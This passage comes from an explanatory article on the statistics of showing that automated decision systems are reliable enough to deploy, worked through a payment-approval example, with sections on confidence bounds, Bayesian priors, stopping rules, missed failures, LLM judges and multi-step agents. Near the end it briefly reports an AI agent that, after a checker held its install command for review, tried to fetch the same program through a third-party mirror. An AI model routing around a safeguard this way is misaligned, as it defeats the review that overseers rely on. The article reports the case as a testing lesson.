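The calculation takes no account of how common good systems were to begin with, so the confidence level is not the probability that the system is good enough, though even specialists describe it as if it were. Ladkin and Littlewood write of a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues define confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the claim is correct.

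Suppose 100 companies each test a different payment system over 3 million decisions. Ten of the systems never fail, and the other 90 fail at just over the tolerable rate. All ten good systems pass, and about 5% of the bad ones, four or five systems, pass by luck. Nearly a third of the systems that pass are therefore bad, although every trial had 95% confidence. If 90 systems were good and 10 were bad, fewer than 1% of those that passed would be bad.

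### Starting from prior beliefs

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that the system is good enough, but the company has to supply a prior, which states how likely it considers each failure rate before the run. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Winkler and colleagues interpret this prior as equivalent to having already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ decisions. After $n$ decisions with no failures, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a$, $b+n$).

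The choice of prior can greatly change the length of the run. The table shows how many clean decisions the payment company would need to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000.

| Prior | Clean decisions | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 3.0 million | 1,500 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): rates near 0 and 100% are likelier | 1.9 million | 960 |
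| Beta(1, 1,000,000): average rate of 1 in a million | 2.0 million | 1,000 |
| Beta(2, 1,000,000): average rate of 2 in a million | 3.7 million | 1,870 |

Under the first prior, the Bayesian answer is the same as the rule of three, so the 19-in-20 reading is right. But that prior treats a failure rate above 50% as being as likely as one below it, which nobody believes about software that a company is seriously considering. Statisticians use both of the first two priors as "noninformative", meaning that they are supposed to have no influence on the result beyond the data. The choice between them often matters little when the data include some failures, but when there are none, using the second prior instead of the first shortens the run by more than a third. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no such prior is really neutral here, and that analysts should use a prior based on what they know.

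They suppose that a doctor expects the new dye to have the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution fitted to these judgements has $a = 0.042$ and $b = 27.96$. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, and the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. This upper limit is a sixteenth of the one given by the rule of three.

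The expected risk fell to a seventh after only 167 patients largely because of the shape of the fitted curve. Before anyone had received the new dye, the curve already gave about a two-in-three chance that the risk was below one in a million, although the doctor had never said so. The 167 patients would probably have shown no reaction even if the new dye were as risky as the old one. Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of the prior over a wide range, and the 95% figure never rose above 0.4%. But they always kept the prior's average at the old dye's risk, and a cautious doctor would doubt that the new dye is as safe as the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by using only the few beliefs an assessor can defend and assuming the worst about the rest.

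### When the bound is too pessimistic

The bound is deliberately high as a precaution, but using it as an estimate in another calculation can make a different risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had previously tested about 13,000 babies without a false positive, so the rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the rate gives a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder, compared with about 5% using the average rate from their Bayesian analysis, 1 in 14,000.

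Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three is too pessimistic for comparing or combining risks. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death. A hospital changes its procedures and then has no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 6%, which makes the new procedures look worse than the old ones. For n cases with no failures, they propose $2/(5n)$ as a best estimate, which approximately minimises the largest expected error. Here it gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement.

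They are right that a bound for one treatment shouldn't be compared with an average for another. But a clean record over 50 patients is very weak evidence of improvement. If the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had about a 61% chance of a clean record. The rule of three shows only that 50 patients are too few to tell whether the new procedures are better or worse.

Adding separate bounds exaggerates the risk. Suppose the payment company splits irrecoverable payments into fraud, duplicates and mistyped amounts, and sees none in 3 million decisions. The bound for each is 1 in 1,000,000, and adding them gives 3 in 1,000,000. Applying the rule once to all three kinds of failure together avoids this and gives a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 for the total.

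The company could sensibly use $2/(5n)$ to budget for losses or to compare the software's likely cost with that of its staff, but the estimate would be a poor test for accepting the software. It falls to 1 in 1,000,000 after only 400,000 decisions without a failure, which takes 200 days. A system that failed at exactly the tolerable rate would pass this test 67% of the time, and one that failed five times as often would pass 14% of the time.

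## Planning for power, for observed failures and for early looks at the data

Requiring 3 million decisions without a failure protects the payment company against a dangerous system, but it also means the company would reject a good system after a single chance failure in those four years.

### How often a zero-failure plan rejects good systems

Write $p_0$ for the tolerable rate and $p_1$ for the system's true failure rate. The run lasts $3/p_0$ decisions, so on average it contains $3p_1/p_0$ failures. The system passes only if none occurs:

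$$P(\text{pass}) \approx e^{-3p_1/p_0}$$

A system ten times better than required passes with probability $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, and one twice as good passes with probability $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the payment system would have to be about 28 times better than required, which at 2,000 decisions a day means one failure every 39 years.

Reliability engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of passing a bad one the consumer's risk, as *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) explains. The payment company bears both risks, since it would suffer the frauds if a bad system passed and lose the savings from automation if a good one was rejected. In *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), a confidence bound controls the chance of passing an unreliable component,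 while the test's owner decides how much risk of failing a reliable one to accept.

The company doesn't know $p_1$, so it should calculate the chance of passing for a range of values before it commits to four years of testing. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the US Defense Department's office for operational testing, recommends plotting these chances as an operating characteristic curve. It sets no default for either risk and asks each programme to justify the levels it chooses.

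### Plans that allow failures

The company can improve the odds for a good system by running longer and allowing a few failures. If it allows $c$ failures, it needs enough exposure that a system at the tolerable rate would have $c$ or fewer only 5% of the time. Writing $m$ for the exposure multiplied by the tolerable rate, the condition is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!} = 0.05$$

With $c = 0$, this gives the familiar 3.00. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, lists the values of $m$ for larger $c$. The table applies these values to the payment system and shows the chance of passing for systems two, five and ten times better than required.

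| Failures allowed | $m$ | Decisions | Time | Twice as good | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 million | 4.1 years | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.74 million | 6.5 years | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.30 million | 8.6 years | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.75 million | 10.6 years | 46% | 93% | 99% |

Allowing one failure makes the run 58% longer but cuts the chance that a system ten times better than required fails the trial from 26% to 8%. It helps much less if the system is only twice as good as required. Even with ten failures allowed, which takes 17 million decisions and 23 years, such a system passes only 77% of the time.

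DOT&E's example shows the same slow improvement. At 10% consumer's risk, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and rejects a good vehicle 58% of the time. Allowing five failures takes 18,550 miles and still rejects it 32% of the time. These rejection rates match a vehicle that averages twice the required distance between failures.

NIST advises planners to keep raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes too long. In its example, a factory has about 1,300 hours to show, at 80% confidence, that a tool runs 400 hours between failures on average. Allowing one failure takes about 1,200 hours, so that is the best plan that fits. For the payment company, 4.1 years may already be too long, in which case no number of allowed failures would make the test short enough.

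Plans that allow some failures also have a practical problem. Few companies would switch on software that had approved a ruinous fraud in the trial, even if the number of failures was within the limit. They would repair it first, and the repaired system would no longer be the one they had tested. Allowing failures therefore makes most sense when no specific fault caused them, for instance when a fraud was so convincing that any reasonable model would sometimes miss it.

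Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object that an allowance for failures can mean either that the tester accepts some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms or that some of the test cases were unfair. They prefer zero-failure tests where testing is cheap and easy to repeat. But repeating a test gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of passing one such test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

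### Showing that the system beats the incumbent

Suppose the company wants evidence that the software makes fewer severe mistakes than its staff, and suppose it knows the staff's failure rate. It can then choose the power it wants and calculate how long the run must be:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

- $p_0$ is now the staff's failure rate, and $p_1$ is the rate the company expects from the software.
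- $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. For 5%, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645, the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.
- $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real improvement. For 20%, which means 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842.
- The square roots measure random variation, because a Poisson count with mean $np$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np}$.

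If the staff fail once in 1,000,000 decisions, the formula gives these lengths:

| True improvement over the staff | Decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% fewer failures | 4.5 million | 6.2 years |
| 50% fewer | 20 million | 27.5 years |
| 20% fewer | 144 million | 197 years |
| 10% fewer | 597 million | 818 years |

The denominator contains the square of $p_0 - p_1$, so halving this difference makes the run roughly four times as long. RAND's estimates of 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles for driverless cars rely on the same relation.

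The formula approximates the number of failures with a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve that fits poorly when the expected number is small. With 3 expected failures, the count can't fall more than 3 below its mean but can rise further above it. Under the normal approximation, the company could stop after 2.71 million decisions with a clean record. But a system no better than the staff has a 6.7% chance of a clean record that long, which exceeds the 5% limit. The approximation works well for the 50% improvement, where an exact Poisson plan allows 12 failures in 19.4 million decisions and has 82% power. With fewer than about ten expected failures, the company should use the exact Poisson sums.

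A company that doesn't know its staff's failure rate can compare the staff with the software directly, because both decide the same requests in a shadow run. It counts only the requests on which exactly one of them failed. If the two are equally reliable, each of these failures is as likely to be the software's as the staff's. By chance, the staff would then account for all four of four such failures 6.3% of the time, and all five of five 3.1% of the time. The company therefore needs at least five failures by the staff before it can claim an improvement at 95% confidence, which takes nearly seven years on average at one failure per million decisions.

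### Showing that the system is not much worse

The company may be content with software that is only as safe as its staff, since it would still save them time. But equally safe software will fail a test designed to show an improvement 95% of the time. The company also cannot take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the two are equally safe, because a short run will hardly ever find one.

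In a non-inferiority test, the company first sets a margin, the highest failure rate it would accept in return for the software's other benefits. The software passes if the run shows that its failure rate is below the margin. The length of the run comes from the same formula, with the margin in place of $p_0$.

Suppose the staff fail once in 1,000,000 decisions, the software is exactly as good, and the company sets the margin at 1.5 times the staff's rate. The company then needs 33 million decisions, or 45 years, for 80% power. A margin of twice the staff's rate reduces that to 10 million decisions, or 14 years. If the software fails half as often as the staff, the test needs only 6.8 million decisions even with the stricter margin of 1.5 times.

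Because a wider margin shortens the run so much, a company in a hurry will be tempted to widen it. It should choose the margin from the losses it could accept, before it works out how long the run will take. It should also keep comparing later systems with the original staff. If the staff were replaced by one system, then a second and then a third, and each failed 1.5 times as often as its predecessor, the third would fail 3.4 times as often as the staff, even though each was just within a margin of 1.5 when compared with its predecessor.

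### Why early looks break the stated confidence

A 95% confidence level applies to a deployment whose end is fixed in advance. If the company checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good, a bad system has many chances to pass by luck.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly these chances add up. It considers a trial of two equally good treatments, with a 5% significance test at each look:

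| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The table assumes normally distributed results, and rare failures behave somewhat differently because most days have none. Checking the data during a zero-failure run is harmless if the company keeps to its plan, since a clean record can reach 3 million decisions only once. Stopping early to reject a system is also safe, because it can't cause a bad system to pass.

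If the company changes the plan after a failure, it no longer has 95% confidence, even though each plan provides that on its own. Suppose it intends to allow no failures in 3 million decisions but, if one occurs, extends the run to 4.74 million under the one-failure plan. A system at exactly the tolerable rate would then pass 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. If the company is also willing to extend the run after a second and a third failure, the figure rises to 11%.

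Medical researchers deal with this by planning a limited number of looks at the data and using a stricter test at each one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, says researchers should set out these adjustments in the trial protocol.

### Confidence sequences

A company that wants to check the data whenever it likes can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the run, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size or stopping point fixed in advance.

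Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, developed a version for counts of adverse events, such as crash reports after a software update. The method resembles betting against a proposed failure rate. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at odds that would be fair if the proposed rate were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the company can rule that rate out.

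With $k$ failures so far, and $L$ failures expected at the proposed rate, the gambler's fortune in the simplest version of their formula is

$$M = \frac{k!\; e^{L}}{(1+L)^{k+1}}$$

With no failures, $M$ reaches 20 when $L$ is 4.74. The payment company would therefore need 4.74 million clean decisions instead of 3 million. The fixed plan that allows one failure is the same length, because the two equations are identical when $k = 0$. After one failure the sequence needs 7.2 million decisions in total, after two 9.3 million and after three 11.2 million.

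A system ten times better than required has a 62% chance of passing by 4.74 million decisions and an 85% chance by 7.2 million. The fixed plan with one allowed failure gives it a 92% chance at 4.74 million, so a good system takes several years longer to pass when the company is free to stop at any time. The company can adjust the formula so that a system with no failures passes sooner. One setting requires only 3.35 million decisions with no failures, but 7.8 million with one failure.

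Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that their confidence sequences for averages gave intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval twice as wide can need four times the data to reach the same width. Even so, a confidence sequence suits a company that expects pressure to end the run early or to extend it after a failure. DISE, a program-testing method from Ray and Thakkar's (2026) *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, uses one so that its results hold whenever testing stops.

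Lindon and Kallus's method also works if the failure rate changes during the run, for example because fraudsters are more active in December. Its bound then applies to the average rate up to the latest look at the data, and that average may differ from the rate in live use.

### What to do after a failure and a repair

If the payment system approves a ruinous fraud during the run, the company will look for the fault and repair it. The simplest policy is to treat the repaired system as new and restart the count at zero. This seems cautious because the company discards the clean decisions it had collected.

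Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that restarting the test after a repair can be too lenient. One of them had taken part in discussions about the protection software of a nuclear reactor, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any failure would lead to a repair and another test, which raised the question of how long that test should be.

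Restarting the test after a failure discards the failure as well as the clean demands before it. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the software is poor, and there may be more faults of the same kind. If the developers can restart as often as they like, even software that never improves will eventually pass. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand would take about 99,000 demands on average to complete 4,600 in a row without a failure, which is feasible on a simulator.

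Littlewood and Wright instead used Bayesian statistics with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. With no failures, the software passes after 4,602 demands. With one failure it needs 6,635 in total, and with two it needs 8,402. The length of the second test therefore depends on when the first one failed:

| First failure on demand | Further clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
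| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Restarting the count after a failure is too lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033 and stricter than this rule if it comes later. For the payment company, at 95% confidence, one failure raises the required total from 3 million to 4.74 million decisions, so the break-even point is 1.74 million decisions, or about day 870. After a failure on day 100, the company would need another 4.54 million clean decisions, while restarting would require only 3 million.

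Littlewood and Wright were uneasy that a late failure could make the next test shorter than the first. They also doubted that a bound on the failure rate was the right requirement, because being 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 does not tell the user how likely the system is to get through the next year. They preferred to set a requirement for the probability of no failures over a stated period of future use. If the company has seen $j$ failures in $n$ decisions, the probability of none in the next $n_0$ is about

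$$\left(\frac{n}{n+n_0}\right)^{j+1}$$

After 3 million clean decisions, the payment system has an 80% chance of getting through a year of 730,000 decisions without a failure. If it fails once, it needs 6.35 million decisions in total to reach the same 80%. Even if the failure came on the last day of the original run, the next test would take 3.35 million decisions. Littlewood and Wright proved that when the required chance of a failure-free period stays fixed, each new test is always longer than the one before, provided the period covers more than one decision.

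These are the total numbers of decisions, in millions, that the payment company would need under each approach:

| Failures so far | Bayesian limit on the rate | Bayesian prediction for one year | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.35 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 9.69 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 13.05 | 11.2 |

The Bayesian limits are the same as the fixed plans, so extending the run by moving down that column also lets a system at the tolerable rate pass 11% of the time. If the company accepts the prior, the 95% is still a correct probability about this particular system, given the record, and the timing of the looks doesn't change it. If the company wants to limit how often bad systems pass, whatever the prior, it should use the confidence sequence.

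These totals are all calculated without assuming that the repair lowered the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend this because nobody knows how much the repaired fault had contributed to that rate, and individual faults can contribute very little. But they admit that their rules don't cover a repair that introduces a worse fault. That worry led to the regulator's policy of restarting, and it is a good reason not to rely on failure-free decisions made by the old version.

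After a failure, the company can guard against both dangers by requiring either 3 million new clean decisions or the number still needed to reach the total required for the failures so far, whichever is larger. It should write this rule down before the run starts, so that the timing of the first failure can't influence it.

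## Whether the shadow run would recognise a failure

A finance department usually learns of a fraud because money is missing. The software in a shadow run moves no money, so its mistakes cause no losses or complaints, and the company has to infer each failure from the log. If the reviewers overlook a failure, they count that decision as failure-free. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list a check that misses true failures as one possible reason for a record with no failures, and say an assessor needs other evidence to rule out such reasons.

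### Correcting the bound for missed failures

Write $s$ for the share of failures that adjudication catches. A system with failure rate $p$ then adds failures to the record at a rate of only $sp$, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-sp)^n$. Setting this to 5%, as in the original zero-failure bound, gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{s\,p}$$

| Share of failures caught | Bound after 3 million clean decisions | Decisions needed to rule out 1 in 1,000,000 | Time |
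|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1 in 900,000 | 3.3 million | 4.6 years |
| 70% | 1 in 700,000 | 4.3 million | 5.9 years |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 6.0 million | 8.2 years |
| 20% | 1 in 200,000 | 15 million | 20.5 years |

Vets use the same correction to show that a country's cattle are free from an infection. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of at least one positive test among $n$ animals as $1-(1-p^*Se)^n$, where $p^*$ is the prevalence the country wants to rule out and $Se$ is the chance that the test detects an infected animal. Vets usually leave false positives out of this calculation, because they retest every positive animal until they have confirmed or dismissed the result. The payment company can treat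 false alarms the same way, but not missed failures, because nobody rechecks a case that seemed fine.

The run can miss a failure because the comparison script never sends it to a reviewer or because the reviewer misjudges it. Suppose the script sends only disagreements between the software and the staff, and the staff also approve 30% of the frauds the software approves. If reviewers recognise 80% of the frauds they see, $s$ is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the run needs 5.4 million decisions. Adding a random 1% of the agreements would barely help, since it would catch at most 1% of the frauds among them. Reviewing every large payment the software approves would be better, and would take at most 20 reviews a day if 1 request in 100 is large enough to cause a severe loss.

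### Estimating the share by planting failures

The company can estimate $s$ by planting known failures in the log. It takes past frauds, writes entries in which the software approved them, mixes these with the real entries without telling the reviewers, and counts how many they catch. Each planted entry should include the decision that staff made at the time, so that the exercise also tests the comparison script.

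Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must retrain.

Planted failures can make reviewers look better than they are. Plants modelled on past frauds, for example, are probably easier to spot than undiscovered frauds, because they copy cases that somebody caught. Qin and colleagues planted 24 faulty upgrades in their simulated robot. Their initial compatibility check blocked all 18 of the clear-cut ones and none of the 6 marginal ones. If they had planted only clear-cut faults, the check would have appeared perfect.

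Planting too many failures causes a different problem, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of cases containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. A company that put frauds in half of its test cases could therefore measure a detection rate of 93% when the true rate in ordinary work was 70% or lower.

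Planting also changes how well people search. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and gave feedback after each extra one. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

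The company should therefore keep planting failures at the same rate throughout the run, since its estimate was measured on reviewers who expect them. It also needs a separate estimate for each kind of failure. If reviewers catch 90% of duplicate payments but only 30% of a new type of fraud, the company should use 30%, because all the software's failures may be of that type. The run would then take 10 million decisions.

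### Carrying the uncertainty into the bound

Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted failures. The estimate of $s$ is then 50%, which gives a run of 6 million decisions, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 27%. At 27%, a system failing at exactly the tolerable rate has a 20% chance of passing that run, instead of the 5% the company intended.

A simple and cautious remedy is to split the permitted 5% chance of error evenly. The company allows a 2.5% chance that the plants gave too high an estimate of $s$ and a 2.5% chance that the software had a lucky run. It then uses the lower 97.5% confidence limit for $s$ and replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.69.

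| Plants caught | Estimate of $s$ | Lower limit | Decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% | 13.6 million | 18.6 years |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% | 9.3 million | 12.7 years |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 47% | 7.9 million | 10.8 years |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% | 4.4 million | 6.1 years |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% | 3.8 million | 5.2 years |

Going from 20 plants to 100 saves almost six years of running in the first case, for very little extra effort. The fourth row shows why a perfect score on a few plants doesn't prove that the reviewers are perfect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the same caution to software that scores language models' answers, treating the software's sensitivity as uncertain even where it missed nothing in the calibration data.

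A Bayesian calculation averages over the plausible values of $s$ instead of using the lowest. If every value of $s$ and of the failure rate were equally likely beforehand, the company would need a run of 6.8 million decisions after catching 10 of 20 plants, instead of 13.6 million. Neither method corrects for plants that are easier to catch than real failures.

### Automated reviewers

No team will read millions of decisions closely, so the company may ask a language model to judge them. A high accuracy score is little evidence that the model would catch a rare failure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most outputs are correct. At one failure in a million, a judge that accepted every payment would be right 999,999 times in a million and miss every failure.

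Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for a judge's errors with a formula from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the chance that it accepts a correct one, $q_0$ is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one, and $\hat\theta$ is the corrected estimate of the share that are correct. People label a smaller set of examples to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. In one example, the judge rejects 70% of incorrect outputs and accepts 90% of correct ones. Even with unlimited judged outputs, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 labelled examples.

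That precision is good enough for comparing chatbots but far too coarse for checking a tolerable rate of 0.0001%. The payment company should use the judge as a filter and send every alarm to a person. If the judge wrongly flags 1 payment in 1,000, it raises two false alarms a day. The company then only has to estimate the share of failures that the judge and the person together catch, which it can do with planted failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that differences between the labelled examples and the real ones can introduce a bias that its diagnostics would not detect.

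### Harm that appears late or never happens

Reviewers can sometimes rely on what happened afterwards, but this depends on what the staff decided:

| Staff | Software | What the company can learn about the software's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | The money leaves, so a fraud may come to light later |
| Refuse | Approve | No money leaves, so reviewers must work out what would have happened |
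| Approve | Refuse | The software would have released nothing, so this is not a severe failure |
| Refuse | Refuse | Neither would have released the money |

In the first row, a supplier may take months to notice that its payment went to someone else. Suppose frauds come to light after 90 days on average, with exponentially distributed delays. If the company closes the log on the last day of the run, it will have learned of 94% of the frauds in a 1,500-day run, but only 27% of those in a 60-day run. It should therefore keep the log open for several months after the last decision, just as the homelessness researchers waited a year for their outcomes.

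Waiting doesn't help in the second row. Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never see whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they chose to investigate further. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper.

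The staff may also have known something that is missing from the log. An employee might have refused an invoice because the supplier said on the phone that it never sent one. Without a note of the call, a reviewer might see an ordinary invoice and mark the software's approval as correct. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. For the losses it studies, the data can only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range.

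The company can avoid much of this by recording the reason for every refusal and by calling the supplier whenever the software approved a large payment that staff refused. Some cases will still depend on opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses ordinary accuracy measures where doctors observed the outcome and expert guesses where treatment decisions had made it unobservable. The payment company could do the same and estimate $s$ separately for each group.

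### Factual and counterfactual adjudication in a self-driving car

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe two ways to judge a safety monitor's decisions. The car's main software proposes a movement, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes. If the monitor allows it and nothing else changes the car's course, later sensor data show whether that was right (factual adjudication). If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so reviewers must reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers might have reacted (counterfactual adjudication). Salako and Muhammad accept that this second judgement depends on the reviewers' model of the traffic.

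In a shadow run, the incumbent's actions affect what happens next, so cases need reconstruction when the incumbent acted differently from the shadow system.

Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 invocations of the monitor, all from one software version and one set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. After adjudication, the log contains two unnecessary interventions, two missed dangers and 49,996 correct decisions. A less detailed log might record only the total of four errors.

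The missing detail doesn't matter while the record is clean, but it can matter a lot after a failure. Suppose the payment company's software is either good or bad. Good software fails once in 10 million decisions, and only by approving frauds. Bad software approves one fraud and one duplicate payment in every million decisions. If the log records a failure without its type, the bad software is 20 times as likely as the good software to have produced it, and the company needs 1.6 million more clean decisions to regain its earlier confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a fraud, the company needs only 1.2 million. If it was a duplicate, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the good software never approves duplicates.

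Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern using conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst case wherever the assessor has no defensible belief. Their assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor fails at most once in about 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions and one error. An assessor who takes the type of error into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to become 95% sure again of the bound the earlier decisions had supported. That is roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores the type of error needs. Here the assessor assumes a tiny minimum probability for each type of error. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types together, confidence falls to zero and never recovers.

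An assessor can choose the most pessimistic prior available and still be dangerously optimistic, because the method is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and model it uses. The case in which confidence never recovers is extreme, because the assessor must seriously consider that the system may almost never make one type of error. But recording the type of each error takes the payment company almost no effort. If an old log omits the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. They assume that the adjudicators' labels are right, so the company still has to correct for missed failures.

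### Agents that act in many steps

The problem is worse for an agent that handles an invoice through a series of actions. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details. At the fourth step, the agent would email the address on the invoice to confirm the details, but the employee phones the number on file and discovers the fraud. If the agent had sent its email, the fraudster would have replied convincingly, and the agent might have paid at step 20. The log contains neither the reply nor the payment, because everything recorded after the fourth step follows from the employee's call, which the agent would not have made.

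If the agent and the staff choose equivalent actions 95% of the time at each step, they are still on the same path after 10 steps in 60% of cases, after 20 in 36%, and after 50 in 8%. Those cases are also likely to be the routine ones. A log of 3 million invoices may therefore contain far fewer than 3 million tests of the final payment, and few on difficult invoices.

Taneja and Weber found that an agent's next step could depend on the response to its last one. When an agent tried to install a program, their software, which checks each command before it runs, held the command for routine review. The agent then tried to fetch the same program through a third-party mirror, and the software blocked this as running remote code. If a person had installed the program without trouble, a shadow log would never have shown the second attempt. A reviewer could not reliably predict such steps from the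 agent's instructions either. In another test, an agent following written documentation ran 144 commands, 50 of which belonged to a class of action that appeared in none of the documentation's code examples.

One partial solution is to put the agent back on the employee's path after every step and ask what it would do next. This tests each choice separately, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The company could also simulate the supplier's replies, though the result would depend on how cunning the simulated fraudster was. The safest option is to judge the step where the agent diverges from the employee, and count emailing an unverified address about new bank details as a failure, whatever might have followed. That makes the trial stricter, since some of those emails would have done no harm.

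Some faults in multi-step behaviour leave traces that can be detected without such judgement. The robot arm in Qin and colleagues' experiment had three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each skill had six sound upgrades and eight faulty ones, with problems such as excessive retrying, wider permissions or weaker recovery. In the shadow stage, the software compared the old and new versions' outputs, their warning signals and the course of each task. It found problems that the sandbox tests had missed, with an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift towards breaking the robot's operating rules in each repetition of the experiment.

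Qin and colleagues also estimated that without the shadow stage, the share of unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2%, while the robot's success rate would hardly change. They calculated these figures mostly from existing logs instead of running the experiment again. The results support using a shadow stage to find this kind of defect, but the defects were frequent. More than half of the upgrades were faulty by design, and the faults showed up several times per repetition, so the experiment provides no evidence about failures that occur once in a million decisions.

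### When a clean record measures the reviewer

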